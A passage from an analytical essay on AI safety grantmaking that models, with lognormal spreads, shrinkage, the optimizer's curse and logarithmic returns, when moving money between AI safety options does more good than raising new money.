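Health interventions can be compared by their measured results, but the results of past research can be a poor guide to how much the options differed when the funder had to choose. If 1,000 people buy lottery tickets and one wins, the tickets turn out to have very different values, although they were all worth the same before the draw. Similarly, five research agendas might have equal chances of success, and only one succeed. A funder looking back would see an enormous gap between them, but she could not have expected to gain anything by moving money from one to another. Since σ measures differences in expected value, data on which past research succeeded would overstate it.

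The health datasets also count every intervention once, however little money it receives, while an AI safety pool contains only what some funder has approved. Suppose the value per dollar of all proposals follows a lognormal distribution with a σ of 1. If funders pay for everything, the best tenth are 3.9 times as good as the average and R is 2.9. If they pay for only the best half, the best tenth of those are 3.1 times as good as their average and R is 2.1. If they pay for only the best fifth, R is 1.6 (all calculated). So good grantmaking leaves less for others to gain by moving money. This holds only as far as funders can recognise good proposals. The worse they are at this, the more the pool resembles the full set of proposals.

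However, a lognormal distribution contains only positive values, while about 70 of the roughly 370 American social programmes in the 80,000 Hours review, or 19%, left people worse off. If some AI safety grants also do harm, the model understates the value of moving a dollar.

AI safety also consists almost entirely of research and policy work, which the health data leave out. If that work varies more in value per dollar than the measured programmes do, σ could be larger than Todd's 0.5 to 1.3. Neither the lottery argument nor the possible extra spread is backed by measurements from AI safety, so the health figures can suggest a range for σ but not a specific value.

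### A survey of people who work on alignment

The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially grantmakers, to put values on things that money might bring about. He received 61 responses and kept 50. Most of those he excluded had failed a question checking that they understood the task.

Respondents compared each item with one additional technical alignment researcher of typical quality, trained by a programme like MATS. One item was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. The median answer implied that this $1 million was worth eight researchers, or $125,000 each. Alexander warned that the answers varied widely and that there were reasons not to trust the median.

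By the same medians, improving American AI policy by 5 percentage points was worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million, or adding 13 technical AI academics or 32.5 people making good explanatory videos. One academic was worth about five new researchers, and one video maker about two (calculated).

These survey numbers compare results without accounting for costs. A video maker worth two researchers is a better use of money than a researcher only if getting one costs less than twice as much. A reader involved in running MATS added costs for one item, taking Alexander's rounded value of $100,000 per researcher and putting it at four to five times what MATS spent to add one person to a cohort. By that estimate, expanding MATS did four to five times as much good per dollar as giving the money to a good grantmaker.

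Another reader objected that the survey asked about a typical graduate, whereas the next person admitted would be weaker. Most participants have also already spent dozens to hundreds of hours reading, or been heavily involved with other organisations in the field, and somebody had to pay for that. The MATS reader replied that mentors choose by their own criteria, not from a single ranking, and rarely compete for the same people, so a larger cohort can include a new mentor with good candidates of their own. This reader thought the last person admitted was worth more than 80% as much as a typical one. The reply addresses quality but not the earlier costs, so four to five is probably too high.

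The policy item drew the sharpest criticism. One reader found it implausible that a 5% improvement in policy was worth only $8.1 million in the country that can regulate all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion government budget. A second replied that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy an improvement of that size. A third thought people were interpreting the "5%" differently. The survey had defined it as moving the expected policy from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible outcomes, as each respondent judged them. Its value depends on how much a respondent thinks those outcomes differ, and one reader who saw little difference still preferred the video makers.

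### Estimates for training and outreach programmes

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and field-building organisation, published models of what several programmes achieve per dollar. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* and a companion analysis of programmes for professional researchers both measure results in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them).

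The models estimate how many years of research participants produce with the programme, subtract what they would produce without it, and divide by the cost. A professor counts as ten scientists, and a doctoral student as a tenth of a scientist. A year of research counts for 20% less with each year of delay.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
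| Atlas Fellowship (for secondary school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Competition to detect hidden behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
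| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| For comparison: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| For comparison: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

By these estimates, the social event is about 6,200 times as good per dollar as the Atlas Fellowship. The seven programmes have a σ of about 2.9, or 1.9 without the best and worst (calculated). Taken at face value, the estimates therefore imply an even wider spread than the health data.

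Most of this gap comes from the cost per participant. An early version of the models assumed the same benefit for every student and the same benefit for every professional, and the social event already looked about 2,300 times as good as Atlas. Reaching one person at the social event cost about $15, because several hundred researchers had already come to the conference at someone else's expense. CAIS notes that social events scale much less well than workshops and prizes, so a funder cannot spend $9 million as cost-effectively as the first $5,200.

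The benefit per participant is much less certain. In the model, the social event adds 150 research years from a few hundred attendees, or roughly half a year each. One reader who went through the code could not see how a single event would achieve that. The reader also noticed that the calculation divided the total gain by 400 attendees, although the model expected about 312 on average, and suspected that one of the numbers was wrong. If dividing by 400 was the only mistake, correcting it would change the result by less than 30%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. An error in the gain per attendee could matter more, because the result is proportional to it and a tenfold error would change the result tenfold.

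When another reader asked how CAIS had estimated changes in research, it explained that it had asked people who ran the programmes what participants worked on before and after, then judged for itself how relevant each topic was. It said it would rather survey participants in future. Readers of the student analysis also struggled to see how one scientist could produce 84 research years in a single year. In the model, the scientist is ten times as able as the average researcher and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 research years before small reductions for time and productivity. However, one reader found that every ability setting in the published files was equal to one.

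CAIS presented the models as a starting point for discussion and described most inputs as quick guesses. It had not discussed the Atlas figures with the programme's main organisers and was judging some of its own work. The unit also excludes the value of policy work, which is a large part of AI safety spending. The estimates are therefore good evidence that the cost of reaching a researcher varies enormously, but weak evidence about how much grants differ in the good they do.

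Coefficient Giving more recently estimated that outside donors could fund work 2 to 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, which implies a far narrower spread. If the marginal grant is at about the 10th percentile of what is available and the better opportunities are at about the 90th, σ is between 0.3 and 0.6 (calculated). Both percentiles are assumptions, and σ is larger if the better opportunities rank below the 90th. But the estimate comes from people whose job is to compare large AI safety grants, and it concerns grants that could absorb substantial funding.

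### Disagreement is not the same as spread

σ describes how much AI safety options differ from each other, so wide disagreement among experts about a single option doesn't show that σ is large. If ten grantmakers value the same researcher at anything from $10,000 to $1 million, we can't tell from that range whether the researcher is a better use of money than a think tank.

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. One reader of Alexander's results thought that people who fit the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. So two judges with the same views might give different answers if they had different people in mind.

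Judges could also agree on every fact about a programme and still disagree about its value, because they differ on whether earlier or later research is worth more. In the CAIS models, research loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, since early work can shape a young field. Someone could equally think that research gains a fifth each year, because future researchers will have more advanced AI systems to study. For a student who will start producing research in eight years, the second view gives a value about 26 times as high as the first (calculated from CAIS's example).

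The survey answers contain signs of this kind of disagreement. A reader who analysed them found that respondents who valued one policy item highly tended to value other policy items highly too, and that the same was true within outreach and within technical research. This pattern suggests that respondents hold different overall views about what reduces AI risk, since random guessing would not produce it.

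Averaging such views can hide large differences. Suppose half the experts think technical research is worth 10 per dollar and policy 1, while the other half think the reverse. Averaging their answers gives 5.5 for both. Yet each camp would expect to gain 9 from every dollar moved to its preferred option, which makes R 1.64 if new money is split evenly. Someone who finds both camps equally convincing would expect to gain nothing by moving money. But if she could find out which camp was right, she could put the whole pool into the option worth 10 per dollar, instead of an expected 5.5.

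A σ of about 1 is a reasonable working value for AI safety grants that funders have already screened, with 0.5 and 1.3 as alternatives. These values are a judgement based on Todd's range, which also contains both of Tomasik's limits for a single field. The CAIS estimates are given little weight because their extremes depend on tiny budgets and guessed effects. Coefficient Giving's figure supports a value near the lower end, but σ may be nearer the upper end if research and policy vary more than health programmes. If the options' values are known and new money is split the same way as the existing pool, R is about 2.9 when σ is 1, and between 1.2 and 4.0 across the range.

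## What uncertain estimates do to the comparison

The exchange rate of 2.9 new dollars for each moved dollar assumes that funders know how much good every option does. In practice they have only rough estimates, and errors usually reduce the value of moving money more than the value of raising it. To move a dollar usefully, a person has to know which of two options is better. If they choose at random, the destination gains on average what the source loses, so the move adds nothing. But a new dollar spread across the pool like the existing money adds the average value per dollar, even if nobody can tell a good grant from a bad one.

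Fundraisers, by contrast, must judge how AI safety as a whole compares with what donors would otherwise support. Consider again the pool with half its money at 1 per dollar and half at 10, where moving a dollar adds 9. If a donor's usual charity is worth 3 per dollar, a new dollar spread across the pool adds 5.5 − 3 = 2.5. Now suppose everyone has overestimated AI safety fivefold, so the true values are 0.2 and 2. Moving a dollar still adds 1.8, but raising one from the donor now loses 1.9, because it produces 1.1 instead of 3. An error that affects all AI safety options equally, such as a wrong estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, therefore matters more to the fundraiser. It leaves R unchanged only if donors would otherwise have done nothing useful with the money.

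### How far an apparent gap shrinks

Suppose a grantmaker estimates that option B does ten times as much good per dollar as option A. Part of that gap is probably error, because unusually high estimates are more likely than others to be overestimates.

To work out how much of the gap is real, assume again that true values follow a lognormal distribution with spread σ. Assume also that the logarithm of each estimate equals the logarithm of the true value plus random noise with standard deviation τ, and that τ is the same for every option. Accuracy, ρ, is the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and true values. It follows that

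ρ² = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

So ρ² is the share of the variance in the estimates that reflects real differences. The best guess for an option lies only a fraction ρ² of the way from the pool's average to the option's own estimate, measured in logarithms. This shrinks the logarithmic gap between any two options by the same fraction, which gives

expected ratio = (apparent ratio)^(ρ²)

If there is as much noise as true variation, ρ² is 0.5 and an apparent tenfold gap shrinks to 3.2-fold. If ρ² is 0.25, the gap shrinks to 1.8-fold.

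The move can also do harm. With σ and τ both equal to 1, there is about a 1 in 8 chance that B is really worse than A despite looking ten times better. The gap between the two logarithms has an expected value of half of ln 10, or 1.15, and a standard deviation of 1. A normal variable falls more than 1.15 standard deviations below its mean about 12.5% of the time.

Shrinkage has the largest effect on the largest claims. The Center for AI Safety's models estimated that a social event at a conference was about 6,200 times as good per dollar as the Atlas Fellowship. If ρ² is 0.5, the expected ratio is 79, and if ρ² is 0.25, it is 9 (calculated). The models' estimates have a spread of about 2.9, but that includes noise, and the true spread is ρ times as large. If the true spread is about 1, ρ is only about 0.34.

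The formula also assumes that estimates err equally in both directions. People who propose moving money often believe strongly in the destination, so a funder may need to lower their estimate of its value before shrinking the gap.

### Choosing the best tenth from estimates

A funder who moves money to the tenth of options with the highest estimates will include some mediocre ones and miss some excellent ones. The earlier formula for the best tenth needs only one change, from σ to ρσ:

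value of the apparent best tenth / average value = Φ(ρσ − 1.28) / 0.1

Weighting each option by the good it does now raises the centre of the distribution of estimates by ρσ standard deviations, compared with σ if the estimates were perfect. When the accuracy ρ is 0.5, the options estimated to be the best tenth are 1.5 times as good as the average if σ is 0.5, 2.2 times if σ is 1, and 3.9 times if σ is 2.

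Subtracting 1 gives R for the same comparison as before, between a dollar moved from an average option and a new dollar allocated the same way as the pool. The table shows R, calculated from the formula, for several levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy (ρ) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6.6 |

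The comparison depends on accuracy (ρ) and spread (σ) only through their product, so halving the accuracy has the same effect as halving the spread. A moved dollar matches a new one when ρσ is about 0.44. That requires an accuracy of 0.44 if σ is 1, and 0.88 if σ is 0.5. An accuracy of 0.88 would be hard to reach when comparing research groups. If new money also goes to the apparent best tenth, R stays below 1, as before. In that case, with σ at 1, reducing accuracy from 1 to 0.5 lowers R from 0.74 to 0.54.

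An accuracy of 0.44 is a modest requirement. If someone compares two options drawn at random from the pool, the one with the higher estimate is really better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 65% at an accuracy of 0.44, 67% at 0.5 and 75% at 0.71. So with a σ of 1, moving money beats adding money to the existing mix if the person moving it can pick the better of two grants about two times in three.

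Nobody has published a measurement of ρ for AI safety grants, though funders could estimate it. If two equally accurate grantmakers score the same proposals independently, the correlation between the logarithms of their scores is ρ², so a correlation of 0.25 would imply that ρ is 0.5. This holds only if their mistakes are unrelated. If both rely on the same reputations and read the same essays, their shared mistakes will raise the correlation and make them look more accurate than they are.

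### The optimizer's curse

A funder who ranks many options and chooses the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if her estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that option expects to gain that much and gets nothing. Luke Muehlhauser points out in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that with 30 such options, the disappointment is about 2.

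The effect weakens as the options' true values get further apart. If the three values are one unit apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the disappointment averages 0.54. If they are two units apart, she picks it 92% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.21. The original paper reported disappointments of 0.22 and 0.05 for these two cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures after a consultant found an error in their simulation.

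If all the funder's estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still her best choice, but the curse makes her overestimate how much better it is, and R depends on that. With σ and τ both equal to 1, an option at the 90th percentile of the estimates looks 6.1 times as good as one in the middle, but the expected ratio is 2.5 (calculated). If the middle option is worth 1 per dollar, she expects each moved dollar to add 5.1 when it will add about 1.5. She might then spend a year persuading a foundation to move money when raising new money would have done more.

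### Should funders discount rough estimates?

In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky criticized donors who multiply a few guesses together and give to whatever comes out highest. One argument he criticized was that charities reducing the risk of extinction must be the best, because saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success is enough.

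He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate accounts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. Under that rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70 (calculated).

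Karnofsky proposes that donors average the estimate of a charity's value with a prior, meaning what they would expect before seeing the estimate, and weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth 10. If the claim's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1. When the error's standard deviation equals the size of the claim, a claim of X has an adjusted value of X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 100 is worth less than a claim of 10. This gives him an answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

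The result that larger claims are worth less assumes that values are normally distributed and that the error grows in proportion to the claim. In the lognormal model with equal noise, making a claim ten times larger always raises the expected value, by a factor of 3.2 if ρ² is 0.5. Karnofsky says his analysis can be extended to logarithms but doesn't work through that case. So the lognormal model supports heavily discounting a very high estimate, but not ranking it below a modest one backed by equally good evidence.

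The order can change in the lognormal model too when the evidence is stronger for some options than for others. Suppose a pool of options has a median value of 1 and a σ of 1. A grantmaker values a training programme with a long record at 4, with a noise of 0.5, and a new research agenda at 10, with a noise of 2. Shrinking both estimates towards the median gives expected values of about 3.4 for the programme and 2.4 for the agenda (calculated). These figures already account for the chance that the agenda is far better than anyone thinks.

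Karnofsky's adjustment for weak evidence helps less within AI safety than his examples suggest. Evidence about malaria nets is much better than evidence about AI research, so his argument can be a strong reason not to move money from nets to AI research. But the evidence for two AI research agendas is often about equally weak, and the adjustment then narrows the gap between their estimates without changing their order.

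Karnofsky also criticises adjustments that look cautious but are too small. A supporter of the charity Deworm the World assumed that 26% of its spending was wasted and concluded that it was still an excellent choice. Allowing for a 75% chance of failure can be too small an adjustment in the same way. It reduces a project's estimated value from a thousand times the median to 250 times, whereas shrinkage alone, with ρ² at 0.5, reduces it to 32 times.

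The weak point of Karnofsky's method is the prior. For a deworming charity, it could be based on the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has measured any of those averages. The choice matters a great deal. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once used a stronger prior, and he says the site's rankings changed dramatically when it switched to a weaker one. He trusts his intuitions about rough estimates more than the formal model.

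Critics of the Bayesian remedy say it replaces the problem of estimating values with the equally hard problem of choosing a prior. Defenders answer that a reasonable prior still removes the predictable part of the error, even if the adjusted estimates remain uncertain. Comparing opportunities without numbers doesn't avoid the curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019), which questions the remedy, points out that a donor who compares informally faces the same uncertainty and potential for bias, and still selects whatever looks best.

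A pool of grants can itself supply part of the prior. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, Smith and Winkler and a separate paper a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and spread of a group of options together with the value of each one. A funder with several hundred scored proposals has enough data for this if she also knows how noisy the scores are. Having two people score some of the proposals would help her estimate that noise.

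### What better estimates are worth

The value of better estimates is the amount of money they influence times the expected gain per dollar. Rethink Priorities' model of research that influences funders calculates the value of reports in the same way.

Suppose a funder with $10 million can choose between option A, which is worth 5 units of value per dollar, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. B is worth 6 on average, so without research she chooses B and expects 60 million units. If she could learn B's true value from a study, she would choose B half the time and get 10 per dollar, and choose A the other half and get 5. Her expected total would rise to 75 million. The extra 15 million units equal the expected value of giving B another $2.5 million in new money.

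Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 75% of the time, B is worth 8 on average after a favourable result and 4 after an unfavourable one. She would still switch to A after an unfavourable result, but the study's value falls to the equivalent of about $830,000. If the study is right 60% of the time, B is worth 5.2 even after an unfavourable result, so she would choose B either way and the study is worth nothing. If the study is right 75% of the time but there is an even chance that she ignores it, it is worth about $415,000, and anyone who could raise that much for the same cost should do that instead.

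Averaging scores from several grantmakers can also improve accuracy. In the model, if four grantmakers each have an accuracy of 0.5 and make independent errors, their average score has an accuracy of 0.76. At a σ of 1, this raises R from 1.2 to 2.0 (calculated). The gain is smaller if their errors are correlated.

To justify spending $1 million, research would have to improve the use of a $200 million pool by 0.5%. That is a low threshold if the research influences how the whole sum is spent. Rethink Priorities sets it far lower in its *Frequently asked questions* about a fund described below, arguing that when hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake, even a 0.001% improvement could justify a million-dollar investment in modelling. But 0.001% of $200 million is only $2,000.

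It is hard for anyone outside a large funder to get money moved in response to research. *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research* asks why so few people study which causes deserve money, even though causes seem to differ by orders of magnitude. A foundation can do research and then shift its own grants. A new research organisation also has to build an audience or persuade other organisations to use its work, and has to convince its own funders that it will succeed. Let's Fund, for example, did useful research but struggled to show that its research could move money. The paper suggests that a large funder could commit in advance to using the results. In the example above, such a commitment would make the $10 million more likely to move in response to research.

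### A trial evaluation of AI safety organisations

The donation platform Manifund has explored whether it could publish evaluations of AI safety nonprofits that donors can rely on, as GiveWell does for global health. In a trial, one evaluator spent about 20 hours trying to compare the cost-effectiveness of further donations to these nonprofits.

There were more than 50 organisations, too many to assess at once, so the evaluator divided them by purpose. Some work on checks that determine whether companies may build or release an AI model, such as safety tests and the policies that require them. Others work on making the models safe enough to pass. The evaluator chose the second group and narrowed it to organisations concerned with AI systems far more capable than people. That left 13, six of which were publicly asking for donations.

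The evaluator could not rank even those six. Donors often had only an organisation's own request for money and sometimes the fact that other funders had not supported it. Open Philanthropy had funded one organisation on the list, Timaeus, but the evaluator could not find out why it had not funded the others, or whether they had applied. Manifund did not have enough staff to examine every organisation. Past performance was also of limited help, because research of this kind takes a long time to show results and can do harm.

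Donors can be wrong to suspect, as they often do, that an organisation without support from the large funders has been turned down for good reasons. Manifund, for example, supported Timaeus several months before Open Philanthropy did. But one case is not enough to estimate how often they are wrong.

Twenty hours is very little, and the evaluator expected to reach quite different views after 100. The trial shows how little an outsider can learn from public sources, but not that ranking is impossible. Staff at a large funder can read applications, interview applicants and see unpublished results, so they should be more accurate. An outsider who wants them to move money therefore needs information the staff lack. Without it, her disagreement with them is more likely to come from her errors than from theirs.

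### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities has made much more use of explicit models. In May 2026, it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, including Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund.

The model first estimates a range of possible values for each fund's cost-effectiveness. It also estimates how quickly that cost-effectiveness falls as the fund receives more money. It then scores every fund under 14 worldviews. Each worldview combines moral views, such as how much a chicken's suffering matters, with an attitude to risk and beliefs about the future. Finally, the model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million, $2 million at a time, using several methods of compromise between the worldviews. After each step, it lowers the scores of the funds that just received money. The launch version used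 nine methods, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now lists six.

Some worldviews also discount extreme estimates. One gives less and less weight to simulated results as they rise above the 97.5th percentile. This is similar to shrinkage, but it trims the range of results for a single fund instead of pulling the fund's estimate towards those of other funds. Rethink Priorities calls the 97.5% threshold a judgement call and says that a different one would have changed the results.

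Several other inputs are guesses too. At launch, the model reduced the value of all work outside AI safety by 40%, to allow for the chance that AI would end or undo that work's effects. The head of Rethink Priorities chose this figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes. When a reader doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare given the pace of AI progress, he replied that raising the reduction from 40% to 90% would send little more to AI safety, because attitudes to risk, falling returns and the compromises between worldviews also limit AI safety's share.

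Another reader worried about bias, since half the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare and nobody on it seemed to specialise in global health. The head of Rethink Priorities answered that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and asked critics to point to specific inputs they thought were wrong. Critics can do this because the inputs are published. But a team whose members share a similar outlook may make the same mistake in many inputs, and averaging 14 worldviews that the team chose would not remove it.

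The fund has moved little money so far. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports grants of just over $700,000. In the comments, a staff member agreed that the value of the next dollar is what matters. But she said the best estimates they could find for the first version, for a charity that campaigns against hen cages, were averages of past spending. She had reduced one of the two estimates by 70% as a rough correction.

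The model compares AI safety with other causes that donors might support, so it is mostly useful for estimating v_n − v_o. It is almost no help in estimating v_d − v_s within AI safety, because it contains only one AI fund. Its weakest comparison is the one closest to AI safety, the split among the funds for catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, the fund's home page, reports lower confidence in this split, which depends on how much of the risk comes from AI, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

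### Spreading money when rankings are weak

If one option is worth 6 per dollar on average and another 5, and neither does less good per dollar as it grows, a funder who cares only about expected value should give everything to the first, however uncertain both figures are. Rethink Priorities argues that giving everything to one cause requires an extremely high degree of confidence. Its conclusion differs partly because many of its worldviews are averse to risk and each one influences the allocation, and partly because returns fall as a fund grows.

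But spreading money sacrifices less value when rankings are poor. Suppose σ is 1 and a funder divides her money among the half of options with the highest estimates instead of the top tenth. If her estimates are perfect, she gives up 57% of the value she would get from funding the top tenth. If their accuracy is 0.5, she gives up 36%, and if it is 0.2, only 17% (calculated). At low accuracy, a funder who dislikes the risk of backing only failures, or whose staff disagree about what reduces AI risk, can diversify without giving up much value.

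Spreading grants across teams can also increase expected value if the funder learns from the early ones. Suppose a funder has $10 million, and each of three research teams is equally likely to produce 2 or 10 units of value per dollar. Giving it all to one team produces 60 million units on average. If she gives each team $1 million, sees how good each one is, and gives the remaining $7 million to the best, she can expect 81 million. If she gives the first $3 million to a single team and switches to another if it proves weak, she can expect 74 million. These gains disappear if the results take so long that she has to commit the rest of the money before seeing them, as often happens in research.

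Diversifying makes moving money less attractive. With a σ of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5, a dollar moved from an average option to the tenth of options that look best is worth 1.2 new dollars allocated like the existing pool. If the funder instead spreads that dollar across the half that look best, it is worth 0.38 new dollars.

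## Diminishing returns and the size of the total budget

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an option does the same good per dollar however much money it has. In practice, value per dollar usually falls as an option receives more money, because organisations do their best projects first. This limits how much money anyone can usefully move. In the earlier example, a conference was worth 2 units per dollar and a research team 5, so the first dollar moved to the team gains 3 units. But each transfer lowers the value of another dollar to the team and raises its value to the conference, since the conference cuts its weakest sessions first. If the two values meet at 3.5, for example, moving another dollar gains nothing, and moving many more does harm.

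So when a funder gets the most out of a fixed budget, the next dollar would add the same value in every option she supports. Moving a first dollar from one option to another then adds nothing, and R is zero. A new dollar still adds as much value as her funding bar, if its owner would otherwise have done nothing useful with it. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), from the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes such a bar. GiveWell's staff set it where they expect to be able to fund every opportunity above it, and they lower it when they expect more money.

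### Logarithmic returns

A common assumption is that every doubling of an option's money adds the same amount of good. If option i receives x_i dollars, the total good is

V = Σ a_i ln x_i

The weights a_i sum to 1 and describe how much each option matters. The next dollar in option i is worth a_i / x_i, so doubling an option's money halves the value of its next dollar.

Suppose funders split $100 million evenly between option A, with a weight of 0.8, and option B, with a weight of 0.2. A's next dollar is worth four times as much as B's. The first dollar moved from B to A is worth 1.2 new dollars if new money splits evenly, and 0.75 if all of it goes to A. The values per dollar become equal when A has $80 million and B has $20 million. Getting there adds

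0.8 ln(80/50) + 0.2 ln(20/50) ≈ 0.193

Making the whole pool m times as large without changing the split adds ln m. Setting ln m equal to 0.193 gives m = 1.21, so the best possible reallocation does only as much good as a 21% larger budget. It moves $30 million to match $21 million in new money divided according to the current split. The first $10 million moved is worth $10.7 million of such new money, the next $10 million is worth $7.5 million, and the last $10 million is worth $3.1 million. A fundraiser who could send all her new money to A instead would need only $13.6 million to do as much good as the whole reallocation.

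If A has a weight of 0.95 and B has a weight of 0.05, A's next dollar is worth 19 times as much as B's, but the best reallocation gains only as much as a 64% larger total budget would. Even if B were worthless, moving all its money to A would only double A's funding. So when two options start with equal funding, reallocating between them can never gain more than doubling the total budget would.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Let s_i be the share of the pool that option i has now. The ideal share is a_i, and moving from the actual shares to the ideal ones adds

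D = Σ a_i ln(a_i / s_i)

This sum, D, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of shares differs from another. It is zero when the two sets match. A reallocation that adds D does as much good as increasing the budget by a fraction e^D − 1. D doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so correcting the same misallocation is equivalent to the same percentage increase in any budget.

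If the current values per dollar follow a lognormal distribution with spread σ, weighting each option by its money, then D equals σ²/2. The table gives calculated results for funders who know the true values, assuming new money is divided in the same shares as existing money.

| σ | R for the first dollar moved from an average option to the best tenth | Share of the pool that has to move | Equivalent budget increase | Average R over the whole move |
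|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 20% | 13% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 38% | 65% | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 4.1 | 48% | 133% | 2.7 |

The R of 2.9 from earlier sections is therefore right for someone who moves a small part of the pool, but too high for a plan to reallocate all of it. The gain is smaller still when funders estimate the options' values poorly. If their estimates have accuracy ρ, they can expect to gain at most ρ²σ²/2. With a σ of 1 and an accuracy of 0.5, a complete reallocation is worth as much as a 13% larger budget, compared with 65% with perfect estimates.

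### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts with a single problem that people will solve once they have spent some amount, but nobody knows that amount even to within a factor of ten. Suppose it lies between $1 million and $10 billion, with each factor of ten equally likely. If x is the lowest plausible cost and y the highest, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

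ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Each doubling of spending then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, whether spending goes from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion (calculated). If z dollars have already failed to solve the problem, the next dollar has a 1 / (z ln(y/z)) chance of solving it. In the example, another $1 million has a 0.22% chance of solving it after $100 million has failed, and a 0.04% chance after $1 billion has failed.

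In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems in a research field range smoothly in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they might spend $10 million on ten problems at $1 million each, then $100 million on ten at $10 million each, then $1 billion on ten at $100 million each. Each batch yields roughly the same benefit as the one before it, for ten times the money.

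The pattern changes little if researchers know more, or less, than this. If they also know the benefits, they start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar, and returns are still roughly logarithmic over a wide range. If they know nothing, they might work on every problem at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in a spreadsheet with 200 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the value of the next unit by 1.9, where logarithmic returns would have divided it by 2. With 100 problems the factor was 1.4, because the remaining effort went into fewer and fewer problems. He doubts that real fields run short of problems in this way very often, because new work tends to raise new questions.

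Some historical evidence supports diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that science produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while its resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt accepts that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole explanation.

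The theoretical argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on problems differing by orders of magnitude. The Effective Altruism Forum post *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that a model in which people take the easiest gains first largely assumes its conclusion. Logarithmic returns are a sensible default only until someone knows more about the field.

Returns may diminish more slowly in young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root, which flattens more slowly, in new ones. Suppose two options have equal funding, but an extra dollar does four times as much good in one as in the other. If the good each does grows with the square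 root of its money, dividing the same money between them in the best way is worth as much as a 36% larger budget, compared with 21% if the good grows logarithmically (calculated). The gain is larger because the better option's value per dollar falls more slowly as it receives more money. AI safety is young enough for this to matter, although a count of contributors is a rough measure of progress.

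### Options that need a minimum amount

The logarithmic formula fails for very small budgets. It implies that a pool would gain an infinite amount by giving a first dollar to any useful option it doesn't yet fund. But real organisations often achieve nothing until they can pay for a team and equipment.

Suppose two proposed testing laboratories each need $10 million to open, and a funder gives each $5 million. Neither opens. Another dollar would achieve nothing at either laboratory, so a funder who compares only their marginal values will find them equal and miss that the allocation is the worst possible. Moving one dollar between the laboratories would change nothing, but moving $5 million would open one of them. Since $5 million of new money would also open one, R is 1 for that sum.

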